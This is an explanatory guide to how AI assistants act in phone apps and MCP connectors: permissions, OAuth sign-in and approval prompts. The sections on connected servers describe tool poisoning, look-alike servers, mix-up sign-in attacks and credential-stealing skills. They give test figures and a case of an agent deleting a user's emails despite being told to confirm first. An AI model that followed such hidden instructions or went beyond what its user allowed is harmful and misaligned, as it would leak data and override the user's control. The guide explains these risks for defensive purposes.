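AppFunctions is Android's system interface through which an installed app offers functions to authorised agents on the device. It requires Android 16 or later. The developer writes an ordinary function and adds an annotation. In a shopping-list app it might look like this:

```kotlin
/**
 * Puts ingredients or other products on the current shopping list.
 *
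 * @param items Product names, one per entry.
 * @return The whole list after the change.
 */
@AppFunction(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun addItemsToShoppingList(
    context: AppFunctionContext,
    items: List<String>
): ShoppingList {
    return shoppingLists.addToCurrent(items)
}
```

The line starting with `@AppFunction` makes the function available to agents, and the comment above it supplies the description. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains the remaining steps. The AppFunctions library generates a schema file that lists the app's functions, and Android uses the file to index them. An agent can then search the index, much as an MCP client sends `tools/list`. The model picks a function and fills in the arguments, and the agent asks Android to run it.

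The agent reaches the app only through Android, which receives the request, checks it, starts the app if necessary and returns the result. To run another app's functions, the agent needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission or a similar one for system software. aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, describes two further checks. The agent must be on a list of approved agents, and either the user or the system must have given it access to that particular app. An assistant from the Play Store therefore can't run another app's functions just by asking the user for permission.

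The app has little control over which agent calls it. Earlier versions of Android gave the app the agent's identity, but according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the identity field is blank from Android 17 onwards. The shopping-list app can switch a function off for all agents, but it can't accept Gemini and reject another approved assistant.

Users have some control, but according to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, agents get "always allow" access by default when the user installs an app, and the user has to go into the system settings to restrict or block it. Few people without technical training will look for that setting. Developers can prevent this default access by declaring that their app supports user control, an option added in version 37.2 of Android's developer interface.

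Android's controls for AI agents may become easier to find. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found a new page in the privacy settings for agents that can read information or act in apps, though the page was still empty on the reviewer's phone. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported the stable release of that update on 10 November, but it is unconfirmed whether the release includes the page.

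### Where the comparison with MCP breaks down

Google compares an app with AppFunctions to an MCP server on the device. As with WebMCP, the tools are similar to MCP tools, but the communication works differently. Google expects agents to consider AppFunctions and remote MCP tools together when handling a request.

The agent calls AppFunctions through Android's own interface instead of sending MCP messages, so a host built for MCP would need translation code and Android's approval. Adding AppFunctions to a shopping-list app therefore doesn't create a connector for Claude or ChatGPT, and it doesn't help iPhone users.

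Google says the main difference is that AppFunctions run on the phone, while a standard MCP server relies on the cloud. The connectors most consumers use do rely on the cloud, but MCP servers can also run on users' own computers, as the first ones did. Running a function on the phone also doesn't guarantee that the data stays there. The agent receives whatever the function returns, so if its model runs in a data centre, the text of an email may be sent there.

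Like WebMCP, AppFunctions use the login and data of software the user already has. However, Android can wake a closed app to run a function, whereas a web page's tools disappear when the tab closes. Since Android 17, developers can also register functions that exist only while a particular screen is open. A recipe app could use one to return the recipe the user is looking at.

### Who can use AppFunctions now

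McCullough (2026), a vice president for Android development at Google, introduced AppFunctions in February as an early beta. On Samsung's Galaxy S26, a user could already ask Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery. Google said that Gemini could also use AppFunctions for calendars, notes and to-do lists on phones from several manufacturers.

Yet the overview described the Gemini integration in May 2026 as a private preview with trusted testers. Both accounts can be true, because a few selected apps can work with Gemini while others have no access. Any developer can write AppFunctions and try them with Google's sample agent, but only a limited number of apps and agents can use the whole system. Registering for the early access programme doesn't guarantee a place. It is unconfirmed whether access has widened since May. A supermarket could prepare its functions now, but it shouldn't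 tell customers that Gemini will be able to use them.

### From Lisa's email to the shopping list

Google's documentation has an example very close to Priya's recipe, without the purchase. The user asks an agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The email app offers `searchEmails`, which takes a query and returns summaries of matching messages. The shopping-list app offers `addItemsToShoppingList`. If both apps are available to the agent, the task goes like this:

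| Step | What happens | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the functions | The agent searches Android's index | Android, by hiding functions from the agent; either app's developers, by offering none |
| 2. Choose a search | The model selects `searchEmails` and writes a query | The assistant, or the user if the assistant asks first |
| 3. Check the first call | Android checks the agent, its access to the email app and whether the function is on | Android, the user through an earlier setting, or an employer through a policy on a work phone |
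| 4. Search the mail | The email app runs the function | The email app, if it doesn't support the request or lacks a permission it needs |
| 5. Pick out the ingredients | The model reads the result and writes a list | Only the assistant |
| 6. Check the second call | Android repeats the checks for the shopping-list app | The same parties as in step 3 |
| 7. Add the items | The shopping-list app changes the list and returns it | The shopping-list app |

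Google lists separate Android errors for missing permissions, disabled functions, functions that don't exist, invalid arguments and requests blocked by company policy. *AppFunctionAppException* adds errors that come from the app itself. A good assistant would correct invalid arguments and try again. If the user or an employer has blocked access, it should say so and stop, without trying to get the same mail another way.

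Each app has its own access check, so the user might have allowed the email app and blocked the shopping list. The agent would then have read Lisa's message without being able to finish the task. It could still show the ingredients in the chat, which is probably more useful than reporting a failure.

Step 5 has the least protection. Android checks whether the agent may call a function, but it can't verify that the ingredients really came from Lisa's recipe. The shopping-list app can't either, because it receives only product names. Also, `searchEmails` returns summaries. If a summary cuts the recipe short, the agent needs another function to open the full message, or the list will lack the last few ingredients.

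The second function returns the complete shopping list, so the assistant can compare it with the recipe before reporting success. The user can delete a mistake in a few seconds. A mistake would be more serious if the second app were the supermarket's and its function placed an order.

### What Siri can do through App Intents

Apps use Apple's App Intents framework to offer actions and content to Siri and other system features. Developers describe content as entities, such as a note or a contact, and actions as intents, such as creating a note. The new Siri relies on schemas, which are patterns Apple has published for particular kinds of content and action.

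Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes how Siri uses them. Entity schemas put the app's content into the index of Spotlight, the iPhone's search system. Intent schemas let people ask for actions in their own words, so developers don't have to list the phrases Siri should recognise. Another feature, View Annotations, links parts of the screen to entities, so someone looking at a recipe could refer to it as "this" without naming it.

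Apple (2026) announced this version, Siri AI, on 8 June. Its models run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers, while the Spotlight index and a component called App Toolbox run entirely on the device. In one of Apple's examples, a user gets a text about a potluck, discusses with Siri what to bring and adds a recipe to the Notes app. Adding noodles to Lisa's shopping list would be a similar task, if the shopping-list app's action fits a schema.

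Many apps have actions that don't seem to fit any schema. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer posting as zulfishah asked about an app that creates tags and attaches them to contacts. Another developer wrote that Apple's engineers had repeatedly said in a question-and-answer session that Siri can discover an app's content without a matching schema but can take only actions that conform to one. If that is right, Siri might find a trail in Apple's sample hiking app but couldn't run a custom action for comparing routes.

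These are developers' reports from the first iOS 27 beta, and Apple may have changed the rule since. Apple's documentation was also ambiguous. According to one page mentioned in the thread, Siri works "better" with intents that support a known schema, which could mean that other intents work too. An Apple representative suggested that a developer whose app contained only plain text use the schema for creating notes.

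The developer who summarised the session proposed a workaround for other apps, but had not tested it. The app would contain its own agent, and Siri would pass requests to it through the schema for messages. This might work for a supermarket whose checkout fits no schema, but it would put a second model between the user and the order, and that model could also misunderstand the request.

Device and country limits also exclude many users. In June, Apple promised a public beta of Siri AI later in the year, starting in English, for the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and all models from the iPhone 16 onwards. It said Siri AI would initially be unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU and on all devices in China.

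It is unconfirmed whether Apple has shipped MCP support for App Intents. iThinkDifferent's *Apple betas lay MCP groundwork for Agentic AI* described code in earlier betas that linked the two, so that other companies' agents might eventually call the same actions as Siri. Apple hadn't announced the feature, and users couldn't see it. Apple's overview of iOS 27 doesn't mention MCP, which makes support less likely but doesn't rule it out. Safari 27 has a server for web developers, but that doesn't show that an assistant can reach iPhone apps. For now, it isn't safe to choose Claude or ChatGPT for an iPhone user on the assumption that it can call App Intents.

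### Connectors on a phone

A remote connector avoids the isolation between apps because it doesn't use the supermarket's app. The user types the request into the assistant's phone app, and the assistant calls the supermarket's MCP server over the internet. This can work on Android and iPhone, even if the user hasn't installed the supermarket's app, as long as the assistant supports connectors on phones.

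The connector can reach only what the supermarket stores in the user's online account. If the supermarket's app keeps a half-finished shopping list on the phone, the assistant can't read it. The app may also show an old basket until it refreshes, even though the assistant has already filled the online one. A user who sees an empty basket may ask the assistant to start again and end up with twice as much flour as they wanted.

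Google is adding many services to Gemini in a similar way. *Gemini is about to work with a lot more* (Sood, 2026) reports connections to Ticketmaster, OpenTable and the medical booking service Zocdoc, among others. *Busy days?* (Diaz, 2026) reports that AI Mode, a conversational form of Google's search engine, gained grocery shopping through Instacart in July. *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Google opened a preview in October of a platform for developers to add their own services. It is unconfirmed whether these connections use MCP, so Gemini users may not be able to connect to a supermarket's existing MCP server.

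### Letting Gemini operate the app

If an app has neither a suitable function nor a connector, Gemini may be able to operate it through its screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the system that makes this possible. Only an assistant preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer can use this system. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission to automate them. Android then runs the apps one after another on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots, taps, swipes and types.

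The app's developers don't have to change anything. The assistant works with the app's existing data, so it can handle requests such as reordering last week's groceries. The user can take over at any point and can watch through a live view, which shows more than a connector normally does, though someone who has gone back to reading messages may not look.

For ordinary users, the main limit is Google's list of supported apps. Gemini's automation started in March 2026 with six apps, all for food or rides. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists 114 apps for the stable version of Android 17 QPR2 as of 12 November, and another 20 in a test version. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a fake app cannot qualify by copying a supermarket's name.

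Google announced that week that the feature was expanding to the UK, India and Japan. In India the list includes Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, so two people with the same phone can get different results depending on which app they order from. Microsoft Outlook and Word are also on the list, but Gemini couldn't yet automate tasks in them. Siddiqui also found the list on two Pixel phones that don't support the feature.

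Siddiqui tested it by ordering a meal through Zomato. Gemini got past an unexpected screen about dark mode, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the right portion and put it in the basket. It also added a free dessert, then stopped and left the payment to him. The dessert was welcome, but Gemini could also add a paid item that the user didn't request, and the user would have to notice it on the payment screen.

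A mobile MCP server is another way to control the screen. Microsoft's *MobileAgent MCP Commands* describes one that communicates with an Android phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a link that programmers use for testing. Microsoft's *MobileExecutor Server* describes how it takes screenshots, taps, swipes and types. The server can reuse its list of on-screen controls for up to five seconds unless the agent has acted since the list was made. If a pop-up appears during that time, the agent may be working from an outdated list.

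This route is useful for developers and researchers because it isn't limited to Google's list of apps. But somebody has to enable debugging on the phone and connect it to the software that runs the server. A relative with technical skills could do this, though they would be leaving a powerful testing connection open on a phone whose owner doesn't understand it. For most non-technical users, that risk outweighs the convenience of having an assistant fill a shopping basket.

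### What a benchmark score means for an order

AndroidWorld, a benchmark from Google Research, tests how well agents operate Android apps. It has 116 tasks in 20 real apps, which run on an emulator (a simulated phone on a computer). The benchmark sets up each task and checks the result automatically, so an agent doesn't pass just by reporting that it has finished.

Midscene, a screen automation tool, completed 93.10% of the tasks on the first attempt, failing eight. Its success rate rose to 95.69% with two attempts and 97.41% with three, leaving three tasks that it failed every time. Agents can evidently operate phone apps well enough for screen control to be practical.

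The first figure is the relevant one for shopping, because an agent can safely retry a failed attempt on an emulator, but a second attempt in a real supermarket app could repeat the order. The score also comes from one tool tested on one set of apps, so it doesn't predict how often Gemini will choose the right flour in a supermarket app whose layout recently changed.

### Ordering the groceries from a phone

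For the £40 order, a connector is the best first choice on either kind of phone, if the supermarket has one and the assistant supports it. It doesn't depend on the app's layout, and the user can still finish in the supermarket's checkout. AppFunctions could become equally good on Android once Google opens them to more apps, but they are still in private preview, so users can't rely on them yet.

Without a connector, an Android user can try Gemini's automation. The simplest way to find out whether it supports the supermarket's app is to ask for a harmless action, such as adding one bag of flour to the basket. If this works, Gemini can add the rest, and the user can check the items, delivery charge and total before paying. On an iPhone, Siri may be able to find Priya's recipe, but the user will probably have to fill the basket in the supermarket's app or use an assistant that can work on the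 supermarket's website.

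## Connecting a service and limiting what it can reach

Before the assistant can find Priya's recipe and fill the supermarket basket, the user has to connect a mail account and a supermarket account. This usually takes a few clicks, but the connections may last for months, including on days when nobody is thinking about groceries. The steps are much the same for any service:

1. Find the service in the assistant's own directory. Open the directory from the assistant's settings, not from a link in an email or a search result.
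2. Check who publishes it. The supermarket itself should run the supermarket connector. If another company runs it, that company receives every search and every change to the basket.
3. Sign in on the service's own page, after checking the address in the browser. Never type the password into the chat.
4. Read the requested scopes. A scope is a part of the account that the sign-in lets the assistant use, such as reading mail but not sending it.
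5. Grant the least that will do. If the page asks for too much and offers no choice, cancel.
6. Remove the connector when it is no longer needed, first in the assistant and then on the service's page for connected apps. Removing it only in the assistant may leave the permission active at the supermarket.

### A connector or a program on the computer

A connector runs on machines the supermarket owns or rents, and it can use only what the supermarket holds and what the user's sign-in allows. A malicious connector can still mislead the model, but it can't open the photos on the user's laptop by itself.

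A local server is a program installed on the user's own computer, normally with the same rights as the user. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, notes that such code runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system. A grocery tool installed this way could read the user's tax returns, and no consent page would mention them.

The sign-in rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) apply only to servers that the client reaches over the web. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the host should take its credentials from the environment it runs in on the computer. In practice, this often means pasting an access key into a settings file.

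Some local servers accept a list of permitted folders, which helps only if the list is narrow. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious tools with a file server that had access to the desktop, the downloads folder and the whole user folder, which contains the other two. The list restricts only the server that applies it. Any other local server keeps the user's full rights unless the host or the operating system confines it to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network.

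According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the updated specification calls for the user's explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server. But a consent prompt gives a non-technical user little basis for deciding whether to run a program. Ordering groceries doesn't require a local server. If a task does require one, such as sorting files on the computer, someone with technical knowledge should choose the program and the folders it can access.

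### What a listing tells the user

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue where apps and developers look up servers. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026, far more than in Claude's own directory. To publish a server, developers have to show that they control the GitHub account or web domain its name is based on. This makes it harder for a stranger to publish under the supermarket's domain, but it doesn't show that the server is safe. Kraishan found that the Registry largely lacked the signing, proof of origin and automated malware checks that older software registries have developed.

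The Registry doesn't record what a server's tools do either. None of its 72,606 version records contained tool definitions, because the format has no field for them. Some entries are also out of date, and 2,548 servers linked to source code that was no longer available.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI review services before adding them to their own directories, so a directory is a better starting point than the Registry. MCP itself doesn't require review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ChatGPT's 2023 plugins, which had to pass automated and human checks before they appeared in the store. The value of a directory listing therefore depends on the company's rules and on whether the company checks a server again when it changes.

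Some assistants also let users add a server by pasting in its address, which bypasses the directory. A non-technical user should treat a request to do this like a request to install software from a stranger.

Popular servers still need review. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and estimated that about 7.6% had a serious weakness, after allowing for the scanner's many false alarms. Servers with more stars on GitHub, where users can mark projects they like, did only slightly better.

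### How the sign-in works

Connectors that need an account use OAuth, an established standard for giving an app limited access without giving it the password. A separate authorization server handles the sign-in. It may belong to the supermarket or to a company that provides logins. The process goes like this:

1. The client sends the supermarket's MCP server a request without credentials. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server.
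2. The client looks up the authorization server and identifies itself.
3. The client creates a one-time secret and redirects the user to the authorization server's page in a browser. The link contains the requested scopes, the address of the supermarket's MCP server and a scrambled version of the secret.
4. The user signs in and reads the consent page, which lists what the assistant wants to do.
5. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code.
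6. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server. In return it receives an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The supermarket's server checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server and that its scopes cover the request.

In the first step, the server should also name the scopes that the client needs. The relevant part of its reply might look like this:

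```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="products:read basket:write"
```

These scope names are invented, because each service chooses its own.

The code passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it, but the attacker can't exchange it for a token without the original secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use this protection and to stop if the authorization server doesn't support it.

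Anyone who steals an access token can act as the assistant until it expires, so authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens. The client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. This is convenient for a task like a weekly order, but it can also keep a connector working after the user has forgotten about it.

The supermarket's token doesn't give access to the user's mailbox. When the client requests a token, it must specify which server the token is for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another one. A server also must not pass the client's token on to another service.

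None of this matters if a server doesn't ask anyone to sign in. Authorization is optional in MCP, and *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which about 41% had no authentication. Having no authentication may be fine for a public recipe search, but not for a server that can reach people's orders. Even when sign-in works correctly, it can connect the user to a dishonest service.

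### Scopes for the recipe and the basket

For Priya's recipe, the assistant needs much less access than either account could give it:

| Account | Too wide | Enough for this order |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, send and delete messages, and change settings | Search and read messages |
| Supermarket | Use the whole account, including addresses, saved cards and orders | Search products, change the basket and reserve a delivery slot |

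The narrower supermarket access covers everything from creating the basket to reserving the slot but leaves out the checkout, so the user pays on the supermarket's own page. If hidden instructions in an email mislead the model, it can't send messages from the user's account or place an order through these connectors, but it could copy private text into a product search.

Even read-only mail access normally covers the whole mailbox, including bank letters and password-reset links. A user who needs only one recipe can copy Priya's message into the chat instead of connecting the mailbox. A mail connector makes more sense for someone who often asks the assistant to find things in old messages.

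The user can choose only among the scopes that a service offers. If the supermarket has one scope for the whole account, the user can only accept everything or cancel on the consent page. The assistant may still be able to fill the basket on the website while the user watches.

The specification recommends that clients request only the scopes they need. If a server doesn't name any scopes in its first reply, the client requests the scopes on the server's list of supported scopes. This list should contain only what basic use requires, but a careless developer could put every scope on it.

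A client can request more access later. If the user later asks the assistant to pay as well, the supermarket's server should refuse the checkout call and name the missing scope. The client should then send the user back to the consent page, requesting the new scope together with the earlier ones to keep them. The page may therefore show a long list with one new item, which a hurried user could miss. Because access builds up this way, removing the connector and adding it again is a simple way to return to a short list.

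Narrow scopes matter more now that assistants often use tools to change things, not just look them up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which found that the share of tool usage involving tools that change something outside the conversation rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Scopes can't set every limit (`basket:write` doesn't keep a basket under £40), so some actions need the user's approval even when the scope allows them.

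### What changed in the sign-in rules in 2026

An ordinary app may deal with only one authorization server, while an assistant may use a different one for each connector. Duende Software (2026), which sells sign-in software, points out that this makes a mix-up attack possible.

Suppose the user adds a recipe service that an attacker runs. The attacker's authorization server forwards the browser to the sign-in page of the user's real mail provider, with a request in the assistant's name. The page is genuine, and the user approves, perhaps assuming that the recipe site lets people sign in with their mail account. The mail provider sends a code to the assistant. Because the assistant started this sign-in with the recipe service, it sends the code there, along with the one-time secret. The attacker can now try to exchange the code and secret for a token that opens the mailbox.

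The July 2026 release counters this with issuer validation. Before redirecting the user, the client must record the issuer, which is the identifier of the authorization server it has chosen. If the response includes an issuer, the client must compare it with the recorded one before sending the code anywhere. In this example, the client recorded the recipe service's issuer, but the response includes the mail provider's, so the client rejects the response.

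The protection has a gap because authorization servers are advised, but not required, to name the issuer. If the mail provider leaves it out, and the attacker's server didn't advertise that it would include one, the client may continue with the authorization. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers accepted this because some authorization servers don't yet send the issuer. They may require it in a later release.

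The release also ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If the supermarket switches to another login company, the client must register with the new one instead of reusing its old credentials, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate. The user may then see an unexpected sign-in page and have trouble telling whether it is legitimate.

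The third change affects how a client identifies itself to an authorization server it has never used. With dynamic registration, the client asks the server to create a record for it. Alpic, a company that works with MCP developers, says Google and GitHub don't support this method, which requires a service to store records for anyone who asks. The July release deprecates it and recommends client metadata documents, which had been part of MCP since November 2025.

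With this method, the assistant's maker publishes a small file on its website, and the file's address becomes the client's ID. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines the format. The file can contain the assistant's logo and the addresses an authorization server may return the user to. The consent page must show the host name of the return address, so a user connecting a web-based assistant can check that it belongs to the assistant's maker.

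This check works less well for apps on the user's computer. These apps may use the return address `localhost`, which means "this computer", so another program on the same computer could pretend to be the assistant. Authorization servers should show an extra warning when an app uses this address.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. They matter more for MCP because one assistant may connect to many unrelated organisations. In July, Anthropic was still rolling out support for the 2026-07-28 release across Claude's products. Users can't tell from a consent page whether their assistant validates the issuer.

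### How a connected server can mislead the assistant

OAuth limits what the assistant can do in an account, but it doesn't check the text that a server gives to the model. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's name, description or schema. The model reads this text along with the list of tools, so a poisoned recipe converter can affect a task that doesn't use it. It might make the model copy a private file into a harmless-looking field or report every request to the attacker. The user may still receive a good answer to the original question.

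Nobody has a precise figure for how common this is. An often-cited estimate of 5.5% comes from a random sample of only 83 servers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) treats this estimate as evidence that the problem exists across the ecosystem, not as a reliable measure of its frequency.

A server can also imitate another one. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of `google-drive-connector` and `google_drive_connector`, which few users would tell apart. Servers with different names may still have overlapping tools. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this to make an agent call the attacker's tool instead of a trusted one. If both the supermarket and a malicious coupon service offer `add_items`, the model could send the shopping list to the coupon service.

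Some servers are safe when the user connects them but become unsafe later. The operator of a remote server can change its tools without the user installing anything. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no way to pin a tool description to the version someone checked, so an old security review may not describe the current tools.

Kraishan looked for changes in the 8,900 Registry servers that had published more than one version. About 51% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes were probably routine, since even a reworded description counted. But MCP doesn't notify existing clients when a server moves, so a user who trusted the old host has no reason to check the new one.

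Kraishan recommends that clients pin what they have approved. A host could store a fingerprint of each tool definition and ask the user, or its own reviewers, to approve any change. This would catch a rewritten description, but not a change to the server's code that leaves the description the same.

With local servers, the software package itself may be malicious. This has happened on a large scale with Agent Skills, a related format. A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts it can run. Li and colleagues report that malicious skills were installed more than 1.7 million times in July 2026 before the campaign was disrupted. The skills collected login keys, cloud credentials and other tokens from developers' computers and automated build systems.

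These were skills, not MCP servers, and the number of installations doesn't equal the number of people harmed. But the major skill marketplaces, like MCP, require no security review, and the scripts can run with the user's permissions. A malicious local MCP server could steal the same things.

### How often poisoned tools succeed

In a comparison published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients against four kinds of tool poisoning. They connected each client to a malicious server, made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers, and watched what happened. "Partial" means that the attack ran into limits or triggered warnings:

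| Client | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Create a phishing link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
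| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The study reports success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor, each based on only four attacks. The 0% leaves out a partial result, in which the logging tool didn't run automatically but remained available if the user asked for it.

The clients also used different models. Several ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor used its default. Some of the protection came from model refusals, so the results don't separate the effects of client design from those of the model. Gemini CLI and Claude Code avoided the phishing link because they run in a text terminal, where the attack couldn't create a disguised link. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only when the testers explicitly told them to.

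Huang and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025, mostly on tools for programmers. Of these, Claude Desktop is the closest to what a non-technical user might have. It showed a tool's inputs before asking for approval, but users had to scroll sideways to read them in full, so stolen text could be out of sight.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test in July 2026. They combined 18 models with 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and with a direct connection to OpenAI's interface, then tried 45 attacks on each combination. They also planted a fake secret and set up a server to receive it, so they could check whether it actually left the test system.

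Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. In about an eighth of these cases, the receiving server got the secret. In the rest, the agent had contacted the attacker's address without the secret or had made a tool call that the attacker wanted. The success rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
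| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The frameworks made less difference. Nine of the 12 setups had overall rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions for attacks. The Pydantic AI framework did better, at 16.6%, because it would not load two tools with the same name, which blocked some attacks before they reached the model.

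In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway. A simple text scanner rejected only 20 of the 45 attacks, and it also rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, while the larger test suggests the opposite. The two aren't directly comparable, because finished products can add approval screens and restrictions that a bare framework lacks. The larger test is better evidence about models, but it didn't include any consumer assistants. Its attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who kept adjusting them to one model would probably succeed more often. A current, resistant model clearly reduces the risk, but it doesn't make an unknown server safe to connect.

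### Which checks the user can do

Non-technical users can do the checks that depend on recognising a familiar company or noticing an unreasonable request. They can't be expected to inspect schemas or compare versions of a program:

| Question | What the user can do | What others have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the real supermarket? | Compare the publisher and web address with the ones they know | The directory verifies the publisher and removes look-alikes |
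| Is the sign-in genuine? | Check the address of the page | The host validates the issuer and protects the tokens |
| Does it ask for too much? | Notice obvious excess, such as permission to send mail | The service offers narrow scopes and explains them clearly |
| Does a tool contain hidden instructions? | Very little | The directory inspects it before listing, and the host checks it again |
| Has a tool changed? | Very little | The host compares it with the approved version |
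| Is a local program safe? | Decline to install it | The host or operating system confines it |

The checks in the right-hand column are often missing. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared known attacks with available defences and found that most defences focused on individual tools, with persistent gaps in hosts and the software supply chain. The host is especially important because it has the tool definitions and can stop a call before it takes effect.

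A warning such as "Only connect servers you trust" doesn't fill these gaps. It may be reasonable advice for a programmer who can read the server's code, and *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes users of agent protocols as still highly technical. But someone who only wants to order groceries can't judge a server that way. An assistant for this person should offer only reviewed connectors by default and keep the options to add a local server or paste in a server's address out of the ordinary settings.

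A relative or colleague who sets up the assistant can also do most of the user's part of the setup in advance. For the grocery order, they could connect the supermarket from the directory without giving the assistant permission to place orders, leave the mailbox unconnected, and show the user where to remove the connector.

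## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

Even a narrow scope can allow actions the assistant should check with the user before taking. Permission to place supermarket orders covers both Priya's ingredients and a £200 hamper, so the host needs a way to decide which calls to run immediately and which to hold until the user agrees.

The main concern is overreach, where the assistant does more than the user asked for. This can happen without an attacker or a faulty tool. For example, an assistant overreaches if it adds vanilla extract because it would improve the cake, or reads the user's bank messages to work out whether they can afford £40.

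### Four ways to decide

The simplest approach is to show the user each action before it happens and ask them to allow or refuse it. This works well when there are few actions, but people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before a study of permission prompts. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

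"Always Allow" gives a tool permanent permission, whatever arguments the model later supplies. Someone who presses it to allow a mail search for Priya's recipe has also allowed a search for bank statements, which they probably didn't intend.

A host can also have a model review each action and interrupt the user only when something looks doubtful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that works this way. It spares the user many approval requests, but the user can't easily predict which actions the reviewer will allow. Companies also use model reviewers to defend against attackers, which is a different task from detecting when an assistant goes beyond what the user authorized.

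Finally, the user can write rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", and the host applies them to every call. The host can refuse to send a call that breaks a rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model. If the user only types the rule into the chat, the model may not follow it. In one widely reported case, an agent deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it to confirm before acting.

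### What a tool's labels can do

All four approaches need some information about what a tool does. In MCP, a server can attach labels called annotations to its tools. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained the four that describe behaviour:

| Label | What it tells the host | Assumed if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It may change things | Skip the confirmation |
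| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something | They may | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It isn't | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside people or content | It does | Treat the result with suspicion |

The supermarket could mark its product search as read-only. It should leave `add_items` marked as unsafe to repeat, because a second call with the same arguments might double the flour.

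None of the four labels means "spends money". `destructiveHint` separates destructive changes from additive ones, so a developer could honestly mark the checkout as non-destructive, since it adds an order and deletes nothing. A host that asks for the user's approval only before running destructive tools would then pay without asking. WebMCP's `consequentialHint` fits a payment much better.

As with tool descriptions, MCP doesn't check whether the labels are true. When the maintainers were first discussing annotations, Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A host can safely act on a label that makes it more careful, because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. It should skip a prompt because of a label only if it trusts the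 server.

Even an accurate label describes only one tool, but a tool's risk can depend on which other tools are available. Searching mail is fairly harmless if the assistant has no other tools, but less so if it can also send messages to strangers. In March, many servers left the labels out, and no MCP client displayed them in its approval prompts.

### How a server asks during a task

The host isn't the only party that can ask a question. The supermarket's server can do so too, through elicitation. Suppose the model calls `check_out` with the basket's ID. The server might return this:

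```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_order": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
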